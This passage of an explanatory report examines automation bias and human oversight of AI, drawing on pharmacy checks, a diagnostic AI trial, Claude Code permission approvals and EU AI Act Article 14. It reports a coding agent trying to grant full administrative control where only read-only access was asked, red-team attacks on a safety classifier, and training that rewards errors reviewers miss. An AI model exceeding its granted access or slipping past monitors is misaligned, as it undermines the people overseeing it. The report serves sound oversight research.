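| Doctor right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

The doctors improved overall because good advice was seven times as common as bad, but they would have scored 87.5% by copying every answer CORA gave. They ended up right in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 cases where it was right. The pharmacists using the pill-recognising AI also made more errors by dismissing good advice than by following bad advice. As with look-alike tablets, the questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the doctors, who did worse on them even before seeing its answer.

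Doctors were much more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no citation supported CORA's. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found CORA's answer convincing. Relying on citations was generally reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the rest.

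### Whether people and AI do better together

Automation bias in medicine is much older than language models. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt of how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another study, incorrect alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

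Among more recent reviews, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that the fluent prose of language models makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. This standard is demanding, and a combination can fail it while still helping people. Chanda's doctors gained nearly 12 percentage points from CORA but remained about 5 points below it. To improve on the AI, a reviewer must overrule it mostly when it is wrong, which is hard for someone who makes more mistakes than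 it does.

In the first pill experiment, pharmacists who saw the AI's boxes met this standard, but the test included more of the AI's mistakes than normal. At its normal accuracy, the AI alone would probably have beaten the combination of pharmacist and AI too.

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most trials of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract their results and use them to keep a meta-analysis up to date. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion, but doctors with AI were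 not shown to be better than the AI alone.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of a safety check because it counts every answer equally. A reviewer who makes several minor answers worse but stops one fatal error may be worth having. This may have been true of the Boston pharmacists, who caught most of the life-threatening errors.

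### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of requests that users rejected had fallen by more than half.

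As with drug alerts, the rate alone doesn't show how many real problems people miss. To measure detection, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

That is far below the 79% of errors that pharmacists caught in Boston, or the 48% of Chicago pharmacies that acted on a dangerous drug pair. Developers might do better on their own projects, where they would bear the loss of a deleted file, but they would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the pharmacists. The testers had no such stake, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in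 the outcome. It gave no false alarm rate for the testers.

### What carries over from pharmacy

Someone approving an AI agent's commands works under much the same conditions as a pharmacist in a busy store. Nearly every item is fine, approving is the quickest response, and the machine can produce work faster than a person can read it. Anthropic writes that permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Responsibility also falls on the reviewer, because the developer who clicked "approve" authorised the command, just as the San Francisco pharmacist authorised the 38½ tablets.

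The comparison is weaker for doctors who consult an AI about a diagnosis. CORA was wrong one time in eight, while technicians in Boston misfilled about one dose in 28. If the rare-target effect holds for these doctors, the AI's more frequent errors should be easier to catch, though this advantage will shrink as models improve.

AI outputs are harder to review without a correct answer to compare them with. A pharmacist can compare a tablet with a photograph of the correct one, but someone reviewing a diagnosis or an essay often has no equivalent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable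 and only 2.59% the other way. Without a reference, they had accepted too much plausible but wrong reasoning.

Order verification is therefore a better guide to most AI review than product verification, because no barcode can show that a prescription suits the patient. The pharmacy results for order verification are worse and less certain. They come from the Chicago test and disputed evidence on alerts, while those for product verification include a clear count from Boston.

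AI errors are also more varied than dispensing errors. Most of the potentially harmful errors in Boston were mix-ups that one scanner could address. An AI-written report can misquote a source, omit an exception or answer a different question, and each kind of mistake may need its own check.

Training a model on people's approval can also make its errors harder to catch, because an error that gets past the reviewer is rewarded just as a correct answer is. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist's failure to notice a wrong tablet doesn't change how the robot packs later ones. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The same reviewers, as careful as before, now catch 16 of those 50, so their detection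 rate has fallen from 50% to 32%.

In this example, training still helps, because uncaught errors fall from 50 to 34. It could do harm if reviewers prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, since the model would then learn to make more of the errors they miss. Either way, a detection rate measured on an early version of a model may be too high for a later one.

Some AI output is easier to check and correct than dispensed medicine. A developer can run a program on test cases before anyone relies on it and can often undo a bad change, whereas a patient can't undo taking the wrong tablet. A reviewer can also ask the model for its sources. As CORA's citations showed, sources help on average but can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

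### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
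- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law. The rule resembles the independent double check in hospitals and has the same weakness, because the same blurred photograph may mislead both people.

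None of this applies yet. Under *Article 113*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as one reason that the technical standards that companies need to comply were late.

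Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but doesn't regulate the bias itself. It also places this duty on the company that builds the system, while many causes of the bias lie with the organisation that uses it, such as how it organises and motivates its staff. A pharmacy software supplier, for example, can redesign an alert but can't hire a second pharmacist. The Act does separately require organisations using a system to assign competent people to oversee it.

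Awareness of the bias may not help much. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't eliminate the problem. Enforcement will also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proving a reviewer over-relied on an AI often requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on the bias. A standard could go further and require a measured detection rate, at least for tasks where experts can construct cases with known errors.

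### Whether oversight duties excuse poor systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. A government can then adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would require institutions, before using an algorithm, to justify it and show evidence that people can oversee it.

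The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that human oversight can create unfounded expectations about how well it works. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, also argues that the human role in EU technology law risks being a formality.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. They propose that oversight reduces risk when the reviewer meets four conditions:

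- **Causal power:** the reviewer can change what happens.
- **Epistemic access:** the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions help explain why a check fails. The San Francisco nurse could have withheld the tablets and surely wanted to protect the boy, but the scan didn't show whether the dose was right. A developer can refuse a command, but may not understand it or may have stopped reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that several people or organisations can share oversight, and that oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

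The pharmacy evidence supports part of each argument. The Boston results show that people can review effectively when they have a clear reference to check against. But Green is right that a reviewer's presence alone proves little. Sterz's conditions identify where oversight might work, but somebody still has to measure whether it does. The four states' rules on dispensing robots don't require that measurement either.

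### Four pharmacy practices applied to AI

An independent machine check has the best evidence so far. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky, and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment (89.0%). The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%), so using both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers' 5% rate on these commands was less than half their overall rate, so the commands were also harder for people.

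The experiment doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would block, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At one company using auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. The classifier is also less independent than a barcode, because it is an AI checking another AI from the same company, and the two might miss the same problems. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

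The classifier can, however, compare a command with what the user asked for, much as a pharmacist compares a product with an order. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier caught an agent trying to assign a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

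Planting errors is easier and safer in software than in a pharmacy. Anthropic's researchers changed only the words on the screen, so approving the request could not damage anything. A company could do the same during ordinary work and tell users immediately when they had approved a planted command. None of the trials described here tested whether regular practice of this kind makes reviewers better. Most also used far more errors than a reviewer would normally meet: 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the altered group's cases in Pakistan. The coding test, with one dangerous command per session, was more realistic and had the lowest detection rate. This is consistent with the rare-target effect, though the tasks differ too much to prove it.

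Almost all the direct evidence on staged sampling comes from Utah's pilots. Many Claude Code users have relaxed checks on their own, without a trial period like Ohio's. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once.

Sampling could replace more of the full review where mistakes can be undone. When reviewers check only a small sample, many scattered errors get through before they find one. That may be acceptable for draft letters that can be corrected later, but not for commands that delete a company's data. AI models also change more often than dispensing robots. Ohio's proposal would require a robot to be revalidated after every material change, and a company that applied the same rule to AI might have to return to full review with each new model.

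Further evidence supports limiting volume. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, or like testers learning that requests are nearly always harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

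Asking people fewer, larger questions may help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% is not a detection rate, but it suggests that they read plans. Sterz and colleagues describe another way to reduce the number of decisions. The machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the machine goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately when restricted to such a set.

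The amount of work to review can grow even when permission requests fall. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they take effect. Unless those colleagues get more time, they will have to check each change faster.
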